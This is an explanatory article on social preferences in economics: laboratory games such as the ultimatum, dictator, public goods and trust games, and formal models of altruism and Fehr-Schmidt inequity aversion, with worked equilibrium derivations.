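# Other-regarding preferences in economics: modelling and testing altruism, inequity aversion and warm glow

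## The games and how people play them

Other-regarding preferences, also called social preferences, depend on what other people receive or intend, as well as on what the person choosing receives. Almost all economic models assume that people pursue only their own material gain. In simple experiments since the early 1980s, however, many people have given up money to help or hurt strangers. Theorists responded with formal models of altruism, in which a person values another's gain; inequity aversion, a willingness to give up money to bring payoffs closer to a fair standard; and "warm glow", James Andreoni's name for the satisfaction people take in their own act of giving, whatever the gift achieves. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this work, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that a large majority of people have some preference of this kind.

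Much of the evidence comes from about ten games. To economists, a game is any situation in which what each person gets depends on other people's actions as well as their own.

### Payoffs, utility and equilibrium

Suppose two strangers have $10 to divide. One, the proposer, can offer the other, the responder, either $5 or $1 and keep the rest. The responder sees the offer and accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The dollars each player takes home are their material payoff. In a model, each player maximises a number called utility. A self-interested player's utility depends only on their own material payoff and rises with it, while other players' utility may also depend on the stranger's dollars.

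A strategy is a complete plan, so the responder's strategy includes an answer to every possible offer, even offers the proposer never makes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If both players care only about money, this game has a Nash equilibrium in which the proposer offers $1 and the responder plans to accept anything. In a less obvious equilibrium, the responder plans to accept $5 and reject $1, so the proposer offers $5. The proposer would lose by switching to $1, and the responder's threat costs her nothing because she never has to carry it out.

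The threat is hard to believe, though, because a responder who cares only about money would accept $1 if offered it. Subgame perfect equilibrium is a stricter concept that rules out such threats by requiring every player's plan to be optimal at every point the game could reach, whether or not play gets there. The usual way to find it is to work backwards from the last move. Here the responder accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1, and the equal split is no longer an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies when the proposer can offer any amount. Cooper and Kagel (2013) note in *Other-Regarding Preferences* that this version of the game has many Nash equilibria, and that subgame perfection selects the one in which the responder gets next to nothing.

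Suppose only the responder's utility changes, so that she assigns a value of −1 to receiving $1 while the proposer keeps $9, 0 to both getting nothing, and 5 to the equal split. Rejecting $1 is now her best move, so the threat is credible, and the only subgame perfect equilibrium is an offer of $5. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) takes this approach, changing the players' utility function but keeping them as rational as those in the textbook.

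### Why the games are anonymous, one-shot and paid

Kindness outside the laboratory is hard to interpret, because a worker who helps a colleague may expect help back and a donor may want a good name. Fehr and Charness (2023), in the working-paper version of *Social Preferences*, explain that this is why so much of the research uses anonymous, one-shot experiments with money at stake. Anonymous players never learn who their partners are, so they have no reputation to protect. In a one-shot game they will not meet the same partner again, so neither generosity nor punishment can benefit them later. Players are paid according to their choices, so being generous or punishing someone costs them money. The player being studied then has a simple money-maximising option, and systematically departing from it suggests some other motive.

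A "one-shot" game can be played over several rounds if partners change each time. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) reshuffled 24 participants into new groups of four every round, so people could learn the game over ten rounds with almost no chance of knowingly dealing with the same partners twice. Some experiments also hid individual choices from the experimenters, and Fehr and Gächter (1998) point out that people still rewarded kind behaviour under those conditions. Fehr and Charness acknowledge that a design that removes friendship, history and reputation may also remove much of what shapes social preferences in ordinary life.

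### Dividing a sum of money

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum between herself and a recipient who has no say. A self-interested dictator gives nothing. Fehr and Charness put the typical gift at around 20% of the money. In *Dictator games*, a statistical summary of the published experiments, Engel (2011) found a higher average of 28.3%, with 64% of dictators giving something. Gifts vary widely. In a well-known 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about a fifth of dictators gave nothing, another fifth gave half, and the rest fell in between. In another experiment, by Andreoni and Miller, about 40% gave nothing and 40% gave half. Practically nobody gave more than half. Researchers disagree about how far such gifts show concern for the recipient.

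A variant of the dictator game adds an onlooker who can spend some of her own money to reduce the dictator's earnings. A self-interested onlooker would never do so, but many onlookers pay to punish dictators who kept too much.

The ultimatum game is the $10 example with any offer allowed. If both players are self-interested, the proposer offers nothing, or the smallest coin available, and the responder accepts. But in the results Fehr and Schmidt collected from several countries, 71% of 875 offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and only 3.8% were below 20%. The share of near-equal offers varied from study to study but never fell below 57%. Responders often reject low offers, and the lower the offer, the more often they reject it.

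Responders reject low offers less often as the stakes rise, but rejections become rare only when the sums are very large. Slonim and Roth tested whether people reject low offers only because doing so costs them little. In Slovakia, they raised the sum 25-fold, from 60 to 1,500 crowns. According to Cooper and Kagel, responders turned down 26% of the offers below half at the lowest stakes and 14% at the highest, while the average offer fell from 45% to 43%. Andersen and colleagues varied the stakes by a factor of a thousand and used instructions that encouraged proposers to make low offers. At the highest stakes, more than three quarters of proposers offered less than 20%, and responders rejected only one offer in 24.

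The near-equal offers are weaker evidence of generosity than they seem. Responders reject low offers so often that a proposer earns the most by offering around 40 to 45%, which is what a purely selfish proposer who understood responders would offer. Forsythe and colleagues separated generosity from self-interest by comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game. When the responder lost the right to reject, the most common offer dropped from an equal split to zero. Much of the proposers' apparent fairness was therefore prudence, but prudence cannot explain the gifts that remained. Rejections are easier to interpret because the responder moves last, has nothing left to guess about, and gives up money to leave the proposer with none.

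### Cooperating when it pays to hold back

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each has $10 to keep or put into a joint fund, and every dollar in the fund pays 75 cents to each player. If both keep their money, they end with $10 each, and if both contribute, they end with $15 each. If only one contributes, that player ends with $7.50 and the other with $17.50. Self-interested players both keep their money.

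Letting one player move first doesn't change that prediction, since a selfish second mover would still defect. But Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously. Second movers often cooperated if the first mover had cooperated, and almost never did if the first mover had defected.

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment y and puts some amount gᵢ of it into a common fund. Player i's material payoff is

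xᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), with 1/n < a < 1.

Each token contributed loses money for the person who gives it, because a is below 1, but gains money for the group, because a is above 1/n. Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens and set a at 0.4. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. One free rider among three full contributors gets 44 and leaves them with 24 each. Self-interested players are therefore predicted to contribute nothing.

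In the early rounds, average contributions are 40 to 60% of the endowment, and then they decline. Fehr and Schmidt examined the last round in a dozen sets of results, covering 1,042 people, and found that 73% contributed nothing. They chose the last round because by then players understand the game and have no future rounds to influence. The share contributing nothing ranged from 54% to 89%, and was lower where the fund paid more. In Isaac and Walker's experiments, it fell from 83% to 57% when the return a rose from 0.3 to 0.75.

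Some versions add a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In Fehr and Gächter's version, each punishment point removes 10% of the target's first-stage income, and the price rises from one token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten. A self-interested player never buys points. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat of punishment should have no effect and contributions should again be zero. The same people played with and without the punishment stage, and their average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

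| Group composition | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players mostly punished those who had contributed less than the rest of their group, and punished them more the further they fell short. Fehr and Schmidt's summary, that roughly 80% of players cooperated fully, describes the fixed groups, where 82.5% contributed everything in the final round. In the reshuffled groups, contributions were scattered across the whole range, and only 14% of players chose the most common contribution, 15 tokens. Punishment raised cooperation in both settings, but cooperation was nearly complete only where people had time to settle on a common standard. Balliet and Van Lange pooled 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment promotes cooperation more strongly in societies where trust is high.

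In 1995, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran a trust game in which two players each got $10 and the first could send any part of it to the second. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the second player decided how much to return. If both players are self-interested, the second returns nothing and the first, expecting this, sends nothing. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, $5.16 on average, and got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 second movers who received a transfer of more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amounts sent depend on details such as whether the partner is real or simulated.

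The gift exchange game has the same structure but is framed as a labour market. A firm offers a wage, and a worker who accepts it then chooses how much effort to supply. Effort costs the worker something but is worth more than that to the firm. Because the wage is already fixed, a self-interested worker supplies the minimum, and so a self-interested firm pays as little as it can. In experiments, firms offer substantial wages, and workers respond to higher wages with more effort. Wages remain substantial even when several workers compete for one job.

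### Markets where one side takes nearly everything

Competition has a very different effect when nobody can respond to a poor deal by putting in less effort. In the market game with competing proposers, several proposers each offer a share of a sum to a single responder, who can accept or reject the highest offer. If the responder accepts, the winning proposer keeps the rest and the others get nothing. In theory, self-interested proposers outbid one another until at least two offer the entire sum. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, ran this game with nine proposers. In all four cities, offers reached the predicted level within about five or six rounds, and the responder received almost the entire sum.

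When responders compete, the advantage shifts to the proposer. One proposer offers a share, several responders decide at the same time whether to accept, and a random draw picks one of those who did. Self-interested responders would accept any offer, so the proposer would offer nothing. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere tested this in 1997 with 50 French francs at stake. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15% of the sum. Fehr and Schmidt cautioned that this was a single small study and that offers were still falling when it ended. In later experiments cited by Fehr and Charness, adding competing responders to the ultimatum game also made offers much more unequal and dramatically reduced rejections.

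### The puzzle

Most of these results are easy to explain separately, but the explanations conflict. Dictators give because they value the recipient's payoff. Responders who reject an offer seem to value the proposer's payoff negatively, since they pay to destroy it. Bidders in the market games act as if other people's payoffs did not matter to them. These differences do not come from studying different kinds of people in different laboratories. Roth and colleagues ran both two-person bargaining and the market game in four cities, and in every city bargaining departed from the self-interested equilibrium while the market reached it. The contrast is even starker in one of Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, where all four members contributed zero in the last round without punishment and all 20 of their tokens in the last round with it.

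A model in which everyone is altruistic, or everyone is spiteful, cannot explain both gifts and rejections. Assuming new tastes for every game would fit all the data but predict nothing about the next game. Fehr and Schmidt propose that some people dislike unequal payoffs while others are selfish, and that the rules of each game determine which of them shape the outcome.

To judge that proposal, or any rival to it, an economist has to write a utility function that specifies exactly how another person's payoff counts, and then solve the games for players who have it. Because dictators in the same experiment range from giving nothing to giving half, the economist also has to describe a population of different types rather than one representative person. The economist must then measure the parameters from people's choices and test whether they predict what the same people do in a different game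 or outside the laboratory.

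## Writing altruism into a player's utility

The simplest way to model an altruist is to add part of the other player's material payoff to her own:

Uᵢ = xᵢ + θxⱼ.

The altruism weight θ is the value the player puts on one dollar for the other person, measured in her own dollars. At θ = 0 she is selfish, at θ = 1 she values the other person's dollar as much as her own, and below zero she would pay to make the other person poorer. Francis Edgeworth gave a similar formula in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), in which a person maximises his own utility plus the other person's utility multiplied by a coefficient of effective sympathy. Economists made little use of the idea until the 1970s, when, according to Dziewulski and Woźny's *On pure altruism* (2026), altruism entered formal economic analysis.

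With this utility, a player gives up a dollar whenever the other person gains more than 1/θ dollars from it. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, a contributed token costs the giver 0.6 tokens and brings the other three players 1.2 in total. She therefore contributes everything if θ is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below, whatever the others do. In the dictator game, the recipient gets exactly what the dictator gives up, so a dictator with θ below 1 keeps all the money and one with θ above 1 gives it all away. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, point out that David Levine's 1998 model cannot explain any dictator gifts because it keeps the weight below 1.

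An altruist will give only part of what they could if a further dollar to the recipient is worth less to the altruist as the recipient gets richer. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, allowed for this in a model of the family, where one spouse gives to the other until the giver values an extra dollar equally in either's hands. Suppose the giver earns $100, the recipient earns $20, and the giver would most like to keep $70 of the $120 and leave the recipient with $50. The gift is then $30. If $10 of earnings moves from the giver to the recipient, the gift drops to $20 and both consume the same amount as before. Becker showed that this holds for any redistribution within the family, as long as the giver still chooses to give something.

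### Caring about money or about happiness

Edgeworth's formula counts the other person's utility, while the one above counts her money. The difference matters when altruism is mutual. Suppose Ann cares about Bob's utility with weight a, and Bob cares about Ann's with weight b:

U_A = x_A + aU_B and U_B = x_B + bU_A.

A dollar for Ann makes Bob happier, which makes Ann happier, which makes Bob happier again. Each round trip multiplies the effect by ab, so with positive weights the total is finite only if ab is below 1. Substituting one equation into the other then gives

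U_A = (x_A + ax_B)/(1 − ab).

With both weights at 0.5 and $10 each, Ann and Bob each have a utility of 20. With both weights at 2, the denominator is −3, so Ann would be worse off for every dollar that either of them received. When ab is 1, the equations have no solution for any positive payoffs.

Where a sensible solution exists, dividing by 1 − ab has no effect on Ann's choices. She behaves as if she put weight a on Bob's money, so an observer cannot tell from her choices whether she cares about his money or his utility. In larger groups, concern can pass along a chain. If Ann puts 0.5 on Bob's utility, Bob puts 0.5 on Carol's, and Carol is selfish, then Ann values a dollar for Carol as much as 25 cents for herself, without caring about Carol directly. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when such systems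 have a unique solution. In the linear case, it is enough that each person's weights on other people add up to less than 1.

Another difficulty is that utility has no natural unit. Suppose a parent with $10 maximises her own money plus her child's utility, and the child prefers more money to less. If g is the gift, 2√g and 4√g describe the child's preferences equally well, because both rank every gift in the same order. Yet the parent gives $1 if she uses the first and $4 if she uses the second. Dziewulski and Woźny make this objection in general form and propose a definition based only on choices. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child always prefers the first parent's choices, whatever the child's tastes. From this they prove that altruists are the people who never override a preference they share with the person they affect. Models of experimental games usually avoid the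 problem by defining altruism over money, which the experimenter can observe.

### The rotten kid theorem

Becker's best-known result about altruism, the rotten kid theorem, holds that if a caring head of household gives money to every other member, each of them, however selfish, does best by maximising the family's total income. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, proves it for a two-stage game in which the children choose actions that determine everyone's income, and the head then redistributes the money. The proof starts with the second stage, where the head picks a favourite division of total income, so each child's consumption depends only on that total. If the head gives every child more when the family is richer, each child wants the total to be as large as possible.

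For example, suppose the head always keeps half the family's income and gives a quarter to each of two children. One child could earn an extra $10 in a way that costs her sibling $30. Family income would fall by $20 and her own consumption by $5, so she declines, even though she cares nothing for her sibling.

The proof assumes that the head is rich enough to give to everyone and that the children care only about consumption. The theorem can fail if a child also values leisure and leisure makes spending more enjoyable, because she can then work too little in order to attract a larger transfer. It can also fail when children choose between spending now and saving, since a child who expects help later has less reason to save. Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak found a dramatic failure when families make all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move house.

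In each case, the child's action changes how cheaply the head can make her happy compared with her sibling, so she may gain from an action that shrinks the family's income. *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, which Bergstrom published in 1989, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for ruling this out. Each child's utility must take the form

uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a),

where a now stands for everyone's actions. Actions may change what a dollar is worth, through A, but must change it equally for every child. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) relaxes the condition somewhat, for heads who treat one child's happiness as a substitute for another's. Even so, the theorem is a poor general guide for altruists. As Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, observes, it conflicts with the strategic advice of James Buchanan's "Samaritan's dilemma", in which people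 take advantage of a helper's charity.

### Altruists in a prisoner's dilemma

In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector faces a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An altruist compares how much she gives up by cooperating with how much the other player gains.

| Other player's move | Cost of cooperating | Other player's gain | θ needed to cooperate |
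|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2/3 |
| Defects | 1 − 0 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1/4 |

A player with θ above 2/3 always cooperates and one with θ below 1/4 always defects. A player with θ between those values cooperates with a defector and defects on a cooperator, because helping a defector requires a smaller sacrifice and does more good. Second movers in experiments do the opposite, cooperating with cooperators and defecting on defectors. When two players with intermediate θ know each other's weights, the only equilibria without randomisation have one cooperating and the other defecting.

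This perverse pattern depends on the payoffs. In the joint-fund game with $10 each and a return of 75 cents per dollar, cooperating always costs a player $2.50 and brings the other player $7.50, so the cutoff is 1/3 whether the other player cooperates or defects. If a player instead gets 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating with a defector, the cutoff is 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Altruists whose weight on the other player's payoff lies between those values cooperate only with cooperators, so they look like conditional cooperators even though they have no wish to return a kindness.

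Players rarely know each other's altruism, however. In Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, each player knows only her own θ and expects the other to cooperate with some probability q. She cooperates if θ is at least the expected cost to herself divided by the expected gain to the other player. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this cutoff is

(1 + q)/(4 − q),

which rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as q goes from 0 to 1.

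Hashidate proves that the number of equilibria depends on two payoff differences. Temptation is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector. When temptation is larger than fear, as it is here (2 against 1), expecting cooperation makes a player less willing to cooperate, and there is only one symmetric equilibrium. If altruism weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, the players with weights above about 0.44 cooperate, and they make up 54% of all players.

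When fear is larger, players are more willing to cooperate if they expect others to, and several equilibria can exist. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2 and weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, either everyone cooperates or nobody does. The same people could reach either outcome, even with correct beliefs about how altruistic others are. But universal defection is unstable in this example. If players expected even 10% of others to cooperate, 14% would want to, and expectations would keep rising.

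Hashidate also considers players who distrust their own beliefs and guard against error by giving more probability to less altruistic opponents. In a game with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, a player starts out 64% sure that her opponent's altruism is above a benchmark of 0.43. As her confidence in that belief falls, this probability drops to 36% and then to about 1%. Hashidate proves that it crosses one half at a single level of confidence and concludes that cooperation breaks down below that level. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the cutoff rule. Under that rule, when temptation outweighs fear, as it does in this game, a player who expects less cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate herself. Self-doubt should undermine cooperation only when fear outweighs temptation.

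### Different weights for richer and poorer people

A single θ treats everyone alike, but people may feel differently about someone richer than about someone poorer. The two-player version of this idea gives the other player's payoff one weight when player i is behind and another when she is ahead:

Uᵢ = (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ if xᵢ < xⱼ,

Uᵢ = (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ if xᵢ ≥ xⱼ.

A positive α means she dislikes being behind, and a positive β means she dislikes being ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. The weight on the other player's payoff is −α when that player is richer and β when that player is poorer. The two weights in each line add to 1, so θ is their ratio. For instance, a β of 0.4 makes a poorer person's dollar worth 0.4/0.6, or 67 cents, to her. Fehr and Charness use the signs of the weights to define four types.

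| Type | Weight on a richer player (−α) | Weight on a poorer player (β) | What the type never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Zero | Zero | Pay to change anyone's payoff |
| Altruistic | Positive | Positive | Pay to lower anyone's payoff |
| Spiteful | Negative | Negative | Pay to raise anyone's payoff |
| Inequity averse | Negative | Positive | Pay to help someone richer |

Separate weights remove the perverse prediction in the prisoner's dilemma. A player's choice against a cooperator depends on β, because defecting would put her ahead, 5 to 0, and her choice against a defector depends on α, because cooperating would put her behind, 0 to 5. With these payoffs, any inequity-averse player with a β above 0.4 cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors.

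Partial gifts are still hard to explain, because utility remains linear on either side of equality. As Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge, an inequity-averse dictator gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above 0.5. A gift of 20% is optimal only if β is exactly 0.5, and then any other gift up to half is equally good.

### The total, the worst-off and equality

Inequity aversion also rules out sacrifices for someone who already has more, which many dictators made in Andreoni and Miller's experiments. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), propose that people want to help everyone, and especially whoever has least. Their utility function mixes a player's own payoff with a measure of the group's welfare:

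Uᵢ = (1 − γ)xᵢ + γ[δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (sum of payoffs)].

Here γ is the weight on the group's welfare and δ is the share of that weight placed on the worst-off player, who may be player i herself. With two players, player i values a dollar for the other player at γ(1 − δ) dollars of her own if the other is richer than she is, and at γ/(1 − γδ) if the other is poorer.

If γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, a player values a richer person's dollar at 20 cents of her own money and a poorer person's at about 71 cents. She would give up a dollar if it brought someone richer more than $5, or someone poorer more than $1.40. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she cooperates with a cooperator (for a utility of 3.6, against 3.5 from defecting) and defects on a defector (1.2, against 1.0 from cooperating), even though she puts positive weight on the other player's payoff whether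 that player is richer or poorer. Conditional cooperation is therefore weak evidence of either inequity aversion or reciprocity.

This function is also piecewise linear, so a dictator with these preferences gives either nothing or half, except in exact ties. Fehr and Schmidt note that Charness and Rabin do not adjust payoffs for the number of players, so the balance between self-interest and group welfare changes with group size. Values of γ and δ measured in pairs may therefore not carry over to a group of ten.

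The constant-elasticity, or CES, function replaces the straight lines with curves:

Uᵢ = [(1 − w)xᵢ^ρ + wxⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≤ 1.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other person's payoff counts, and ρ sets the trade-off between equality and the total payoff. At ρ = 1, only the weighted sum of the payoffs matters. As ρ falls, unequal payoffs become less attractive. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but its limit there is the Cobb-Douglas function, under which a dictator spends a fixed share w of her money on the recipient. As ρ approaches −∞, only the lower payoff counts.

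Experimenters can infer ρ by changing the price of giving. Suppose a dictator has $10 and w = 0.2, and the experimenter either passes her gift on unchanged or triples it.

| ρ | Gift when passed on unchanged | Gift when tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.59 | $1.58 |
| 0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| −1 | $3.33 | $2.24 |

The first dictator gives more when each dollar she gives up brings the recipient more. The third gives less, because a smaller gift now gets the recipient closer to equality. Andreoni and Miller, and later Raymond Fisman and colleagues, varied the price of giving in this way to estimate CES functions for individual people.

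CES handles partial gifts well but has trouble with giving nothing and splitting equally, the two most common choices in some dictator games. If w is positive and ρ is below 1, the first cent is extremely valuable to a recipient who has nothing, so the dictator always gives something. At a one-to-one price, the dictator splits the money exactly equally only if w is exactly 0.5 or the dictator cares only about the lower payoff. The piecewise-linear functions predict gifts of nothing or half, and very few in between.

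### Why altruists never reject an offer

An ultimatum responder who rejects $1 out of $10 lowers both players' payoffs, so rejecting gives lower utility under any function that rises with both payoffs. The linear model with a positive θ, Charness and Rabin's function and CES therefore all predict that the responder accepts. Charness and Rabin acknowledge the problem and extend their model so that a player cares less about someone who has misbehaved.

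A fixed negative weight can explain the rejection, because a responder with θ below −1/9 dislikes the proposer's $9 more than she likes her own $1. But she would never give anything as a dictator or cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. An inequity-averse person could reject the offer and also give and cooperate, because she dislikes being behind as well as being ahead. She is behind when she receives the $1 offer, and ahead when she holds the dictator's $10 or defects on a cooperator.

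## Solving bargaining and market games with inequity-averse players

Fehr and Schmidt's utility function starts with a player's own material payoff and subtracts a penalty for inequality. With two players it is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where max(z, 0) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. This is the function with separate weights for richer and poorer people, written so that the penalties are visible. A player with α = 1 who has $4 while the other has $6 gets a utility of 4 − 2 = 2.

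With n players, she compares herself with each of the others and averages the penalties:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other players. Suppose she has $6, the others have $10 and $2, and her weights are α = 1 and β = 0.5. She is $4 behind one player and $4 ahead of the other, so her utility is 6 − 4/2 − 0.5 × 4/2 = 3. The $8 gap between the other two does not enter the formula, because she cares only about how her own payoff compares with theirs.

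### What the weights mean in dollars

A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the richer player at least (1 + α)/α dollars. This threshold is $2 when α = 1 and $1.25 when α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α.

Fehr and Schmidt require β, which measures how much a player dislikes being ahead, to be at least 0 and below 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer player. At β = 1, she would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they consider implausible. The lower limit excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but argue that they hardly affect the outcome of these games. For instance, a bidder who enjoys being ahead is even keener to outbid the others.

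The remaining restriction is that β is no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. The evidence comes from a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank divisions of money between themselves and someone else. People strongly disliked getting less than the other person, and many also disliked getting more, but less intensely.

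Dividing by n − 1 keeps the effect of inequality from growing with the size of the group. Without this division, a player who was a dollar behind each of nine others would lose nine times as much utility from inequality as a player who was a dollar behind a single opponent.

Equal payoffs are a reasonable standard of fairness in a laboratory, where strangers arrive as equals and are randomly assigned roles. Outside the laboratory, an economist would first have to find out whom people compare themselves with. Truman Bewley's interviews suggested that workers in non-unionised firms compare themselves only with colleagues in their own firm.

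### The ultimatum game

Working backwards, start with a responder who has received an offer of a share s of the money. Rejecting it gives her a utility of 0. If s is below one half, accepting puts her behind by 1 − 2s, so her utility is

U = s − α(1 − 2s).

She accepts if this is at least 0, which means that s must be at least

α/(1 + 2α).

The responder accepts any offer of half or more, because with β below 1 she would never give up her larger share just to remove her advantage.

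| α | What a dollar must destroy for her to spend it | Smallest share she accepts | Out of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She never spends it | 0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $3.00 | 1/4 | $2.50 |
| 1 | $2.00 | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| 4 | $1.25 | 4/9 | $4.44 |

The threshold climbs quickly at low values of α and then flattens out, approaching one half without reaching it.

If the proposer knows the responder's α, his offer depends on his own β. For offers up to half, each extra dollar he offers costs him $1 and narrows the gap by $2, which is worth 2β to him. He therefore offers half if his β is above 0.5 and exactly the responder's threshold if it is below 0.5. If it equals 0.5, he is indifferent between all offers from the threshold to half. He never offers more than half, since that would cost him money and put him behind.

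With $10 to divide and a responder whose α is 1, a selfish proposer offers $3.33, and so does a proposer with a β of 0.4, even though he dislikes being ahead. A proposer with a β of 0.6 offers $5, and would do so even if the responder were selfish and would accept $0. An offer of a third therefore shows the lowest share the responder would accept, but only that the proposer's β is no higher than 0.5.

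The responder never rejects an offer in this equilibrium, because the proposer knows the lowest offer the responder will accept. Real proposers have to guess, so their best offer depends on how α varies across the population.

Since α can take any value from zero upwards, the model can accommodate any offer up to half. Cooper and Kagel describe Avner Shaked's broader objection that a theory with so many possible parameter values can predict almost anything. Cooper and Kagel agree that the model has problems but think that requiring exact predictions is too strict. The objection is much weaker for the market game with competing proposers, where the model makes the same prediction for every permitted α and β.

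### Why competing proposers give everything away

Suppose n − 1 proposers bid for a single responder and the highest offer is s. A losing proposer earns s less than the responder and 1 − s less than the winner. These two gaps add up to 1, and he earns the same as the other losers, so his utility is −α/(n − 1) however high the winning bid is.

If he wins with a bid of at least half, he has 1 − s, is behind the responder and is ahead of the other proposers. Subtracting the loser's utility from the winner's gives the benefit of winning:

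(1 − s)[1 + (2α − (n − 2)β)/(n − 1)].

With β below 1, this is positive for every s below 1, so he prefers winning to losing at any bid below the whole sum, however inequity averse he is. A larger α strengthens this preference, because winning moves him from the bottom of the group to nearer the top.

Suppose nine proposers compete over $10 and the highest rival bid is $9. A proposer with α = 1 and β = 0.6 has a utility of −1.11 if he loses and about −0.42 if he wins by bidding slightly more. He dislikes both outcomes because the responder gets nearly everything either way, and he can't prevent that by bidding low.

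If several proposers are tied below the full sum, any of them can guarantee a win by offering a cent more. A bid so low that the responder would reject it cannot last either, because any proposer could offer half instead, which she would accept. Bidding therefore stops only when at least two proposers offer the full sum. If only one did, that proposer could lower the bid and still win.

The result holds even if the players know nothing about one another's preferences. That would explain why the market game ended the same way in all four cities that Roth and colleagues studied, although responders in Slovenia and the United States rejected ultimatum offers significantly more often than those in Japan and Israel. However, self-interest predicts the same market outcome, so the result shows that inequity aversion is compatible with fierce competition, but not that any bidder was inequity averse.

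### Competing responders

When one proposer faces several responders, each responder's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose there are two responders, both with α = 1 and β = 0.6, and the proposer offers $1 out of $10. If both accept, each has an even chance of getting the dollar. One responder's utility is then as follows.

| | The other accepts | The other rejects |
|---|---|---|
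| She accepts | −4.15 | −3.30 |
| She rejects | −5.00 | 0 |

If the other responder rejects, a responder can make all payoffs equal by rejecting too. If the other accepts, the proposer gets his $9 whatever she does, and she can only choose whether to compete for the dollar.

The same reasoning applies to an offer of zero, since rejecting it changes nothing if at least one other responder will accept it. So there is always an equilibrium in which every responder accepts every offer and the proposer offers nothing unless his own β is very high.

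Better offers are possible only if all the responders would reject anything lower. With everyone else rejecting, a responder will join them if s is no higher than

α/[(1 − β)(n − 1) + 2α + β].

For α = 1 and β = 0.6, this limit is 33% with one responder, 29% with two and 22% with five. It approaches zero as the number of responders grows, because a responder's gap with the proposer becomes a smaller part of the average. The responder with the lowest limit determines the highest offer the group can hold out for. If even one responder has α = 0, she will accept anything, so the only equilibrium offer is zero.

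Competition also makes the proposer less willing to share. Giving a dollar to one responder narrows the average gap between him and the responders by n/(n − 1) dollars, which is $2 with one responder, $1.50 with two and $1.20 with five. He therefore shares equally voluntarily only if β is above 1/2, 2/3 or 5/6 respectively. A proposer with a β of 0.6 would offer half when facing one responder but as little as possible when facing two.

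### Who can enforce an equal outcome

In both market games, inequity aversion has little effect because no single competitor can make the outcome equal. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only when none of the competitors can punish the player on the other side of the market by destroying some of the surplus.

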